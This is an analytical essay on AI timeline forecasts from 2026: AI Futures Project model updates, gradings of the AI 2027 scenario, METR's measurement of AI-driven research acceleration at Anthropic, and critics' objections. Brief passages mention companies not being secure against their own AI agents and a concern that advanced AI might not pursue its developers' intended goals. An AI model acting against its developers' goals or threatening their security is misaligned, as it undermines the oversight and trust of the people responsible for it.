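|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
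| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's output. He narrowed the range slightly because the methods agreed, and moved the median one month earlier because of the scenario's new grade. The model's own median was therefore about December 2027, five months before the date from the simple calculation.

Lifland again placed his forecast for AC later than the model's and expected a faster takeoff, for the same reasons as in December.

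Halstead's model runs gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He saw some reasons to expect AC sooner. He expected companies to spend more on datacenters than the model assumed, because the team had not updated those inputs since December. P-Zero Research, a new evaluation group, had also found in unpublished preliminary work that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. On the other hand, he thought poor judgment or misaligned behavior might increasingly limit how useful AI coders are. These problems already reduce uplift, and the trend in uplift would slow if companies fixed them more slowly than they improved technical skill.

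He also changed the length of the takeoff. He gave each simulation a maximum time from AC to TED-AI, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, to allow for AI's effect on chip production. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for delays that a simplified model misses. These changes make very short and very long takeoffs less likely, though the numbers are his guesses.

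Between April and August, the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians grew slightly, from about 24 months to 26. A reader pointed out that the two medians were not converging even as the predicted dates got closer to the present. Lifland called this somewhat concerning, and another member of the team said it was causing increasing angst. The new methods had replaced the dispute about time horizons with disagreements about inputs.

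### Two changes in what the forecasts mean

The forecasts are now conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, without slowdowns such as government limits on training. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasters allowed for such slowdowns, but the team admitted that it had not thought much about the question and that some members had left them out.

Kokotajlo's November 2027 date therefore doesn't mean that he gives AC a 50% chance of existing by then. Anyone who expects governments or AI companies to slow AI development would need a later date. The change also makes the forecast harder to grade. If governments restrict AI and AC has not arrived by 2030, the forecasters and their critics could disagree about whether the restrictions caused the delay.

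The other change is that the August version simulates the leading company's training run. In the earlier version, a better algorithm improved the company's AI as soon as researchers found it, but in reality the company has to train a new model before it can benefit. Simulating the training run makes very fast takeoffs less likely and takeoff somewhat slower overall. The team first built the simulation for *AI 2040: Plan A*, its scenario of a deliberate slowdown, where it needed to know how limits on training compute would affect progress.

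At the same time, because of P-Zero's results, Lifland raised his values for how quickly AI's research taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3, and for how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, from 3.7 to 4 times. Both changes make takeoff faster, so they partly offset the time for retraining. P-Zero had not published the results, so outsiders could not check them.

The team also removed a shortcut that had made AC arrive too early. The code had set the current pace of research to what it would be without AI. Once AI began to help, this made the estimate of the effective compute behind recent gains too low, and so also the estimate of how much more AC would need. The simulation then combined that low requirement with a future in which AI did speed up research.

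### The second grading

In August, the AI Futures Project put real progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. February's headline figure of 65% came from the lower end of the team's averages at the time, which ranged from 58% to 84%. The improvement from one range to the other is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

The team had also changed what it counted. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. Removing SWE-bench Verified, one of the scenario's worst results, probably raised the average, while removing growth in total computing power, one of the best, probably lowered it. The team also left out the computing budget of the scenario's leading Chinese company because it lacked data. It now estimated uplift separately for public AIs and for AIs inside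 companies.

Taken at face value, the two grades imply that progress sped up. In the nine months to the end of 2025, progress ran at 65% of the scenario's pace and covered about six months of the story. If the pace over the whole period to mid-August was 75%, progress covered about six and a half months of the story in the next seven and a half months, or nearly 90% of the scenario's pace. This is only a rough indication because the measures changed.

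Kokotajlo used a pace of 75% to date AC, which moves the start of 2027 in the scenario to about the end of July 2027. A 60% pace would move it to early 2028. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and applying the 75% pace to that date instead gives October 2027, almost the same as his median.

Uplift again had by far the slowest pace of the measures related to AI capability, partly because of the same lowered starting estimate as in February.

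The team judged the scenario's account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. The account of mid-2026 was more of a miss. In the story, China's leaders recognize AI's importance, combine the country's AI projects and prioritize acquiring chips. The team had seen no sign of this and thought it would probably have heard if it had happened. The scenario was closer on how far Chinese models trail the best American ones, which it puts at about six months, compared with about seven on ECI. Its figure of 12% for China's share of the world's AI computing power also still seemed reasonable.

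In the story, OpenBrain also has better security than real companies do. By mid-2026, it can withstand criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. The team did not think Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that standard, because neither was secure against its own AI agents. The team thought the companies might do better if the standard covered only model theft.

The largest numerical error concerned public attention. In the scenario, AI becomes much more important to the public, but the results of the survey the team used to measure this had not changed. The team suggested that the survey was perhaps a poor measure, since AI seemed more prominent than a year earlier. One reader replied that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it, and that the survey deserved more trust than their impressions. This reply is strong because the team chose the survey before it knew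 the result.

Public attention has little to do with the pace of technical progress, however, and the team agreed that it should perhaps have left this measure out of the timing calculation. Leaving it out would have raised the average and brought the dates forward. The measure still belongs in any grade of the scenario as a whole.

### The markers for the end of 2026

The first grading left four numbers to check at the end of 2026:

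| Marker | Scenario | Real-world evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI software R&D uplift | 1.9x | Faster with AI but under 2x at Anthropic, August |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $55 billion | Over $10 billion at Anthropic, February |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | $965 billion for Anthropic, May |
| 80% time horizon | About three working weeks | 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, February |

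For uplift, the answer depends on whose estimate of researchers' productivity is right. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, researchers would have to be about 3.2 times as productive for research to go 1.9 times as fast. The 4x from Anthropic's surveys would give a research speedup of 2.1x, Kwa's central guess of 2.5x would give about 1.7x, and Greenblatt's 1.7x would give only 1.3x. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe that the research was moving twice as fast. That is compatible with a speedup of 1.9x, but also with a much smaller one.

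Revenue looked the most likely to reach its marker. If Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year from $10 billion in early February, it would reach $55 billion in early November. Sevenfold growth would get it there around the end of December, and fivefold growth in late February 2027. The trends that the AI Futures Project had extended in April would take both Anthropic and OpenAI past the marker.

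Anthropic's valuation would have to grow to 2.6 times its size in the seven months after the company's May funding round to reach $2.5 trillion by the end of December. In the seven months before that round, the highest valuation of any AI developer had not quite doubled, from OpenAI's $500 billion in October 2025.

The time-horizon marker was the furthest from being met. To get from 70 minutes in February to three working weeks (120 hours) in December, the horizon would have had to double 6.7 times, or about once every month and a half. Mythos Preview probably closed part of the gap. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more in April. If its 80% horizon was a quarter of 16 hours, or four hours, that left about five doublings in under nine months. METR could not have confirmed a three-week horizon with its existing tasks, since none of them takes a person longer than 30 hours.

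## The November 2026 forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027

On November 5, 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Five days later, and less than three months after its August forecasts, the AI Futures Project moved its timelines earlier again. All of its forecasters now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI development.

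### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until then, outsiders had estimated AI's effect on AI research mainly from staff surveys and from trials with programmers outside the AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on data from inside a leading company. According to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future one. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

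*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) pointed out that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it all together.

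Readers can therefore check the trend in benchmark scores, but not most of what led METR to its view of the causes.

### How METR measured the acceleration

The central public evidence is a trend in AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

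| Analysis | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI, under other reasonable choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall estimate for Anthropic | About 2x, with 1.3x or 3x not surprising |

At 1.9x, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at its earlier pace in one year. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9x too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own scores are the better guide to its progress.

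The unreleased models strongly affect the result. Their scores make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single large jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, as Mowshowitz (2026) explained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Public models alone would leave room for that argument. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had previously estimated about 1.7x, and the newer internal models raised this to 1.9x.

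A jump could still account for part of the acceleration. METR's recent trend rises by about 29 points a year, and a 1.9x acceleration implies that the earlier rate was about 15. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That is still a large acceleration, but the slope after the jump matters more than the jump itself to a forecaster who expects the recent pace to continue.

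METR's estimate covers "well-specified" tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that someone can check. Most benchmarks consist of such tasks, and progress on messier work could be slower.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, Lorica reported, but thought that other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025.

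Anthropic's private estimate was similar. In its public risk report in August, the company had said that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a factor of two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

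That wording mattered because Anthropic used a doubling of the pace as a risk threshold. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From twice as fast to a 1.7x speedup from AI

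The AI Futures Project needed a figure for AI's contribution alone because its model simulates how AI speeds up its own development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the figure at 1.7x in their November 10 post, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

METR's two central figures lead to about the same number. Suppose the doubling is the product of two factors, one from AI and one from everything else. If AI accounts for 80% of the combined effect on a logarithmic scale, its factor is 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74, and the other factor is 2 to the power 0.2, or 1.15. If AI instead accounts for 80% of the added speed, its factor is 1.8.

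The result depends much more on the size of the acceleration than on which of these calculations a forecaster prefers. Keeping AI's share at 80% on the logarithmic scale gives the following:

| Total acceleration | Where the figure comes from | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | Low figure that would not surprise METR | 1.2x |
| 1.4x | All developers' models | 1.3x |
| 1.63x | dprkay's slope after a jump | 1.5x |
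| 1.9x | METR's main AECI analysis | 1.7x |
| 3x | High figure that would not surprise METR | 2.4x |

AI's factor also depends on how much of the increase AI caused. If AI caused only half of a doubling, its factor would be 1.4x. The AI Futures Project's 1.7x is a fair reading of METR's best guesses, but it combines an uncertain measurement with an attribution that METR called a guess.

### Five months ahead of the scenario

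The AI Futures Project found that this speedup came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. The scenario doesn't reach the same AI-driven speedup until spring 2027, around when its leading company gets a superhuman coder (SC).

A rough calculation gives a similar or slightly smaller lead. The scenario's figures are for algorithmic research alone, which AI speeds up by 1.9x at the end of 2026 and by about 5x when SC arrives in March 2027. If algorithms account for half of all progress, as assumed in the April 2025 forecasting model, speeding up overall progress by 1.7x requires a 2.4x speedup in algorithmic research, because (2.4 + 1)/2 = 1.7. The scenario's speedup passes 2.4x between the end of 2026 and March 2027, two to five months after METR finished its work at Anthropic.

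This is a sharp reversal, because uplift was the scenario's worst result in both earlier gradings. In February, the AI Futures Project put uplift's pace at 0.17x. If uplift is five months ahead in November 2026, it has covered 24 months of the scenario in 19 months, a pace of about 1.26x.

The project estimated that uplift was about nine months behind the scenario at the end of 2025. Moving from there to five months ahead would have required two years of the scenario's progress in ten months, which is implausibly fast. Some of the change therefore probably comes from a different way of estimating AI's contribution.

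The earlier estimates relied mostly on surveys and the impressions of the project's staff, whereas METR measured how fast models were improving and then judged how much of the change AI had caused. The earlier grades were too low if AI was helping more than people noticed, but the new figure is too high if METR credited AI with gains that came from elsewhere. The February grade was also low partly because the project had revised its starting estimate, a change unrelated to progress in 2026.

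The five-month lead applies only to AI's effect on the pace of progress. The project did not regrade revenue, valuations or the scenario's other predictions in November. A similar speedup also does not show that Anthropic had an AI like the story's superhuman coder.

### What a 1.7x speedup requires

When a company's staff become 1.7 times as productive, its progress speeds up by a smaller factor. Research also depends on computing power for experiments, so extra labor has diminishing returns. Better algorithms produce only part of AI progress. The rest comes from training on more chips, and more productive researchers do not make chips arrive sooner.

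Greenblatt's formula from Redwood Research's analysis of Anthropic's staff survey, with its exponent of 0.55 and its two-thirds share for algorithms, shows how large the difference is:

| Staff productivity | Algorithmic research | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 2.5x | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 3.7x | 2.05x | 1.7x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.75x |
| 10x | 3.5x | 2.7x |

On these assumptions, a 1.7x speedup of all progress requires staff to be about 3.7 times as productive, or nearly five times as productive if algorithms account for only half of progress.

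Kwa's method, which assumes that AI helps only with coding, implies that making researchers 3.7 times as productive would take almost 14 times as much useful code. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's merged code per person had increased only eightfold, and some of that code probably had little value. If METR's estimate is right, either coding had sped up a lot more by October or AI was also helping with other parts of research.

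Before the METR report, Greenblatt had estimated that if Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive, AI progress would speed up by 1.75x. He wrote that believing this would halve his median estimate of the time until AI matches humans at AI research, from five years to two and a half. METR's figures imply almost exactly that speedup. They fit much less well with Anthropic's claim that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of around 40x, since no staff survey had come close to that number.

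### Five simple ways to date a superhuman researcher

The AI Futures Project had built its August forecast around the Automated Coder (AC). In November it concentrated on SAR, which requires AI to be good at choosing and interpreting experiments as well as at coding. Lifland and colleagues used five simple methods and a modified version of their full model:

| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
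| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of labor uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on how automated its research is | Late 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a 1.7x speedup | February 2027 |

The research taste method assumes that AI keeps getting better at choosing experiments at its recent rate. The project measures taste in standard deviations among human researchers. According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), AI's taste in the project's model rises by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace.

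At twice that pace, AI would gain six standard deviations a year. A researcher better than 99.9% of others is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. An AI that matched the median researcher in September 2026 would reach that level in about six months, in March 2027. An AI that started two standard deviations below the median would need four more months and get there in July. Nobody has directly measured AI's research taste across real projects, so much of this method's precision comes from an assumed starting point. The project's own result was July or September, depending on whether the calculation allowed for uncertainty in the inputs.

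The labor uplift method extends the trend in how much more productive staff say AI makes them. It gives the latest date. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, which could make the date too early. But it could also be too late, because the curve is exponential and leaves out AI's effect on the pace of research, and the project had reasons to expect faster growth.

For the third method, the project extrapolated from a graph from Anthropic showing what share of its research and development tasks had reached each of several levels of automation. Todd made a similar extrapolation in a post quoted by Mowshowitz, projecting that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of the year. As in August, it is hard to know how long the last few tasks will take.

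The method based on ECI points depends on how much each gain in capability speeds up research. The project calculated that the factor by which each point multiplies AI software R&D uplift must have been growing recently, and it assumed that this factor would keep growing at a steady rate. To use invented numbers, if each point raised uplift by 1% a year ago and raises it by 3% now, each point would raise it by 5% a year from now. A company that gains 29 points in a year would multiply its uplift by 2.4 at 3% per point and by 4.1 at 5% per point.

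The date then depends on how much AI was already helping a year earlier. If the staff's estimates are accurate, the method gives December 2027. If AI was giving no meaningful help then, the entire speedup happened within a year, so the growth is steeper and the forecast moves earlier, to July 2027.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, built the last of the simple models. It predicts superintelligence in about a year, and the project inferred that SAR would come before then. But the prediction holds only if there is a software-only singularity, in which better algorithms lead to further improvements faster and faster without additional chips. Under Lifland's December 2025 settings, there was a 38% chance of a related possibility, in which better research taste alone would have this effect. Davidson's model therefore helps estimate how fast such a process would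 go, but adds little evidence that it will happen.

Most of these methods give dates in the second half of 2027, but they are not independent. They rely heavily on recent data from Anthropic, and several extrapolate a trend that has been fast for only about a year.

### Filtering the AI Futures Model

The project kept its full model and input ranges but discarded simulations that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining simulations, with AI speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026, the median date for SAR was February 2027.

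That is earlier than the simple taste method's date for two reasons. First, the simulations start from a higher point, since in the middle case AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Second, the full model includes the effect of further automation, so progress keeps speeding up on the way to SAR.

Lifland and colleagues then added a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2x in May 2026. This moved the dates later because many of the earlier simulations had reached 1.7x through even faster growth, which would have continued into 2027. Growth from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is still very fast. The amount above 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months.

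The filter has a serious weakness. Under the August settings, few simulations match METR's estimate, and those that do tend to combine several inputs that all favor rapid progress. If the real cause of the acceleration is something the model leaves out, these simulations match the present for the wrong reasons and could be badly wrong about what comes next. Selecting for 1.7x also treats METR's best guess as a measurement. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3x, and simulations that match that figure would give a later date.

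### The new forecasts

All of the forecasters predicted that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, though none simply adopted February 2027. The forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. The METR report was the largest single influence on both forecasts.

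The forecasts had moved much earlier since August. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland had put his median for AC at January 2030 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. He now expected SAR, a harder milestone than AC, more than two years before that date.

The new dates are close to those in the original AI 2027 story, in which SAR arrives in August 2027 and superintelligence in December. The post's subtitle was "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". However, the forecasters disagreed about whether TED-AI was more likely than not to arrive in 2027. ronbodkin gives the project's median for TED-AI as July 2027, but that cannot be every forecaster's median, since the least confident gave only a 35% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

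Other people who expect rapid progress were a little more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The TED-AI forecast goes further beyond METR's evidence, which concerns AI research rather than every kind of expert work. Tadepalli (2026) makes this objection at length in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*.

The project also called for the kind of slowdown that its forecast assumes will not happen. AI companies would pause or substantially slow development of their most advanced systems, and an international agreement would follow. The project thought that companies were not on track to make SAR pursue the goals its developers intended, and that China could probably steal the method for training it. If governments or companies act on the project's advice, this forecast will be as hard to grade as the August ones.

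### Why the model did not foresee it

In August, the model projected faster progress with Kokotajlo's settings than with any other forecaster's. Even with his settings, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by at least 1.7x in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues wrote that this much acceleration was very unexpected and concluded that the model had been wrong.

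They considered both wrong input values and mistakes in the model's structure, but described the analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidates for an error was how the model treats coding by AI that has almost reached AC. This is plausible because human coders remain a bottleneck in the model until AI can do nearly every coding task. If companies benefit more than expected from AI that can do most but not all of the coding, research would accelerate well before full automation.

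The filtered simulations suggest another possibility, that AI's research taste was already better than the project had assumed. Which explanation is right matters for 2027, because better taste could keep speeding up research after faster coding has stopped helping much.

The forecasters' estimates of current uplift were another likely source of error. In August, Kokotajlo had estimated coding uplift at 2x. By Kwa's method and Greenblatt's assumption about the share of progress that comes from algorithms, that would make overall progress only about 1.1x as fast. The same calculation with Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code gives about 1.5x, a much larger effect than the forecasters had assumed, although they had good reasons not to take the code figures at face value.

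Other forecasters had also expected less. Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz thought they should have been less surprised. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before the METR report.

Lifland had repeatedly set his date for AC later than the model's, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. This was reasonable, because corrections to the project's earlier models had mostly moved the dates later. But if METR's estimate is right, the mistake this time had made the model's date too late, and his adjustment added to the error.

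## Objections to the November forecast

The AI Futures Project used METR's assessment of Anthropic to forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, then used that forecast to predict an AI that matches or beats top experts at nearly everything (TED-AI). Lifland and colleagues published the forecast quickly, invited corrections, and thought it very unlikely that modeling errors would undermine the main conclusions. Most critics questioned what METR's evidence means rather than the modeling.

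On November 22, Tadepalli raised the widest range of objections. He had earlier written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but had grown less comfortable with the position he took in it.

### What researchers would give up to keep AI

METR described informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work. In October 2026 the reported speedup reached 12x. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Tadepalli and Ajeya Cotra used them in explainers to show that AI's help could account for the entire acceleration.

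Tadepalli's explainer had assumed a 7x speedup. He later calculated that if AI made every researcher 7 times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to giving up frontier AI. He suspected that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

Two common assumptions reproduce his percentages. The first, which the AI Futures Model also makes for coders, is that a larger staff speeds up work only by the square root of the increase. A 7x speedup is then worth 49 times the staff, and a company could lose 48 of every 49 researchers and break even. The second is Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labor, which leaves 0.45 for experiment compute. For a speedup of s, the break-even losses are

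staff: 1 − s⁻², and experiment compute: 1 − s^(−0.55/0.45).

| Speedup per researcher | Break-even loss of staff | Break-even loss of experiment compute | Source of the speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 41% | 27% | OpenAI's survey |
| 1.7x | 65% | 48% | Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos Preview |
| 3.7x | 93% | 80% | Needed to speed up all AI progress by 1.7x |
| 7x | 98% | 91% | Tadepalli's explainer |
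| 12x | 99% | 95% | Anthropic's October poll |

The middle row matters most for the forecast. On Greenblatt's assumptions, the project's 1.7x figure is right only if researchers would rather lose nine in ten of their colleagues than lose their AI.

OpenAI had asked its researchers about such trades for *Research acceleration* (2026), its November 18 report on how coding agents affect its work. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Keeping 60% of the staff implies a speedup of (1/0.6)^0.5, or 1.29x. Keeping 70% of the computing power implies (1/0.7)^(0.45/0.55), or 1.34x. Both are about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by only 1.10x to 1.12x. Tadepalli expected the true effect to be larger, but not by much.

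However, the 1.3x figure is relative to GPT-5.2, a late-2025 model that was already useful, so it understates AI's total help. If GPT-5.2 alone made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total would be about 2x. For the total to reach 7x, GPT-5.2 would have had to make them more than 5 times as fast, but Anthropic's staff reported average speedups of 2.5x to 3.2x from their own models that winter. GPT-5.2 is also close to the right baseline for explaining METR's result, because METR compared recent progress with progress up to October 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI.

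Tadepalli gave two reasons why people might report such high numbers. He had written his own review of the METR report in eight hours instead of a full workweek, a 5x speedup, but that burst of work was not typical. He also suspected that people who call themselves 12 times as productive would hesitate to say "1,100% more productive". In a survey that METR published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Even an accurate report of speed can therefore overstate the gain in research.

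The best evidence against a figure as low as 1.3x is based on code output rather than impressions. Kwa started from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code and found that the uplift from coding agents alone was above 2x in every economic model he used, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. That condition may not hold. Anthropic could narrow the dispute with little effort by asking its own researchers OpenAI's question, with no AI at all as one of the alternatives.

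### More chips for experiments

Tadepalli pointed out that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main explanation, but not faster growth in experiment compute. He thought the latter was extremely likely, because a company should give its researchers more chips as they become more productive.

In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend speeds up algorithmic research by 2^0.45, or 1.37x. Algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, so overall progress runs 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI. The same model shows how much extra compute would be needed to change METR's conclusion. The table assumes that the overall pace has doubled:

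| Experiment compute relative to trend | Staff productivity needed | Speedup from staff productivity alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.3x | 2.0x |
| 2x | 3.0x | 1.6x |
| 2.8x | 2.3x | 1.4x |
| 4x | 1.7x | 1.2x |

Tadepalli expected experiment compute and AI's help to matter about equally, which corresponds to the third row. Experiment compute would then have to be nearly three times its trend. If it were only twice its trend, AI's contribution would be 1.6x, slightly below the forecast's 1.7x. The objection could therefore lower the project's figure substantially only if Anthropic has moved a great many chips to experiments.

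After seeing internal data, METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which leaves some room for other causes. But Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking how well METR's evidence separates the two explanations. Monthly figures for Anthropic's experiment compute would do much to settle the question. They would also help with forecasting 2027, because a company has only so many chips it can move from other uses to experiments.

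Grendel1209 (2026) raised a related doubt, based on OpenAI's data, in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a LessWrong post. Grendel1209 noted that OpenAI researchers' use of coding tools had risen about 900% since July and that code per contributor had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. Grendel1209 argued that because OpenAI's best model was not far behind Anthropic's, a similar speedup should be visible at OpenAI unless the two companies were automating research in entirely different ways.

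This counts against a large effect from AI, although researchers might be running bigger or better-chosen experiments instead of more of them. OpenAI had warned about such a gap in September, in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). It wrote that overall progress probably would not keep up with its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

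### Google DeepMind's return

If better internal AI makes a company much faster, the companies with the best internal models should increase their lead over the rest. Tadepalli had expected Google DeepMind to fall behind in this way. The research firm SemiAnalysis had argued that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier developer, citing departures from its reinforcement learning teams and poor use of its chips. Six months earlier, the public model used to judge Google's position was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was far behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

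By November, two new Google models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, were scoring very well on benchmarks. Tadepalli had seen no good explanation of how DeepMind could have caught up if its internal models were weaker than its rivals'. DeepMind's published results on automating research also looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. He concluded that AI's help was not yet critical in deciding which company leads.

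He accepted that DeepMind was probably still behind on unreleased models, so comparing public models would make it look closer to the lead than it was. DeepMind may also have sped up with the help of its own AI. METR estimated a 1.4x acceleration across all developers, which suggests that progress sped up beyond Anthropic. DeepMind's return is therefore better evidence against one company running away with the lead than against faster progress in general. Knowing when each company's internal models first reached a given score would be more informative than knowing public release dates.

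### Tasks with and without clear answers

On November 20, METR published new measurements of public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people much longer than those in its old suite.

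The growth rate supports the forecasters, and it seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the task times METR assigns to human workers, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at 3.6 months per doubling that shifts a date by only about four months. The analysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also make the doubling time wrong.

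Still, 3.6 months is only slightly shorter than the four months Kokotajlo had assumed in April. The result confirms that the trend was fast but is not separate evidence that progress had recently doubled in speed.

AI did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work, and to choosing a new research direction, because success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

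The evaluation test is directly relevant to the SAR forecast because, in the middle case of the project's filtered simulations, AI already had a median researcher's taste by September 2026. Models with that much taste should have produced at least a few designs that METR wanted to use. The trend is more favorable to the forecasters, since newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, so nobody can say with confidence when AI will match a top researcher.

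Likewise, METR (2026) judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research. It based the comparison with Fable 5.1 mainly on Mythos 5.2's performance on a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on information from Anthropic. METR made these observations on September 23, before it finished its larger assessment of Anthropic.

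Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, found an even larger gap between benchmarks and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google had measured on their internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The curve in the original AI 2027 scenario gave horizons 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

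A factor of 33 is far above Greenblatt's April guess of two to three. It is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's rate. Some of the difference may come from how people time the tasks. A company that times its own experienced staff will measure much shorter horizons for the same AI than METR, which times people new to the code.

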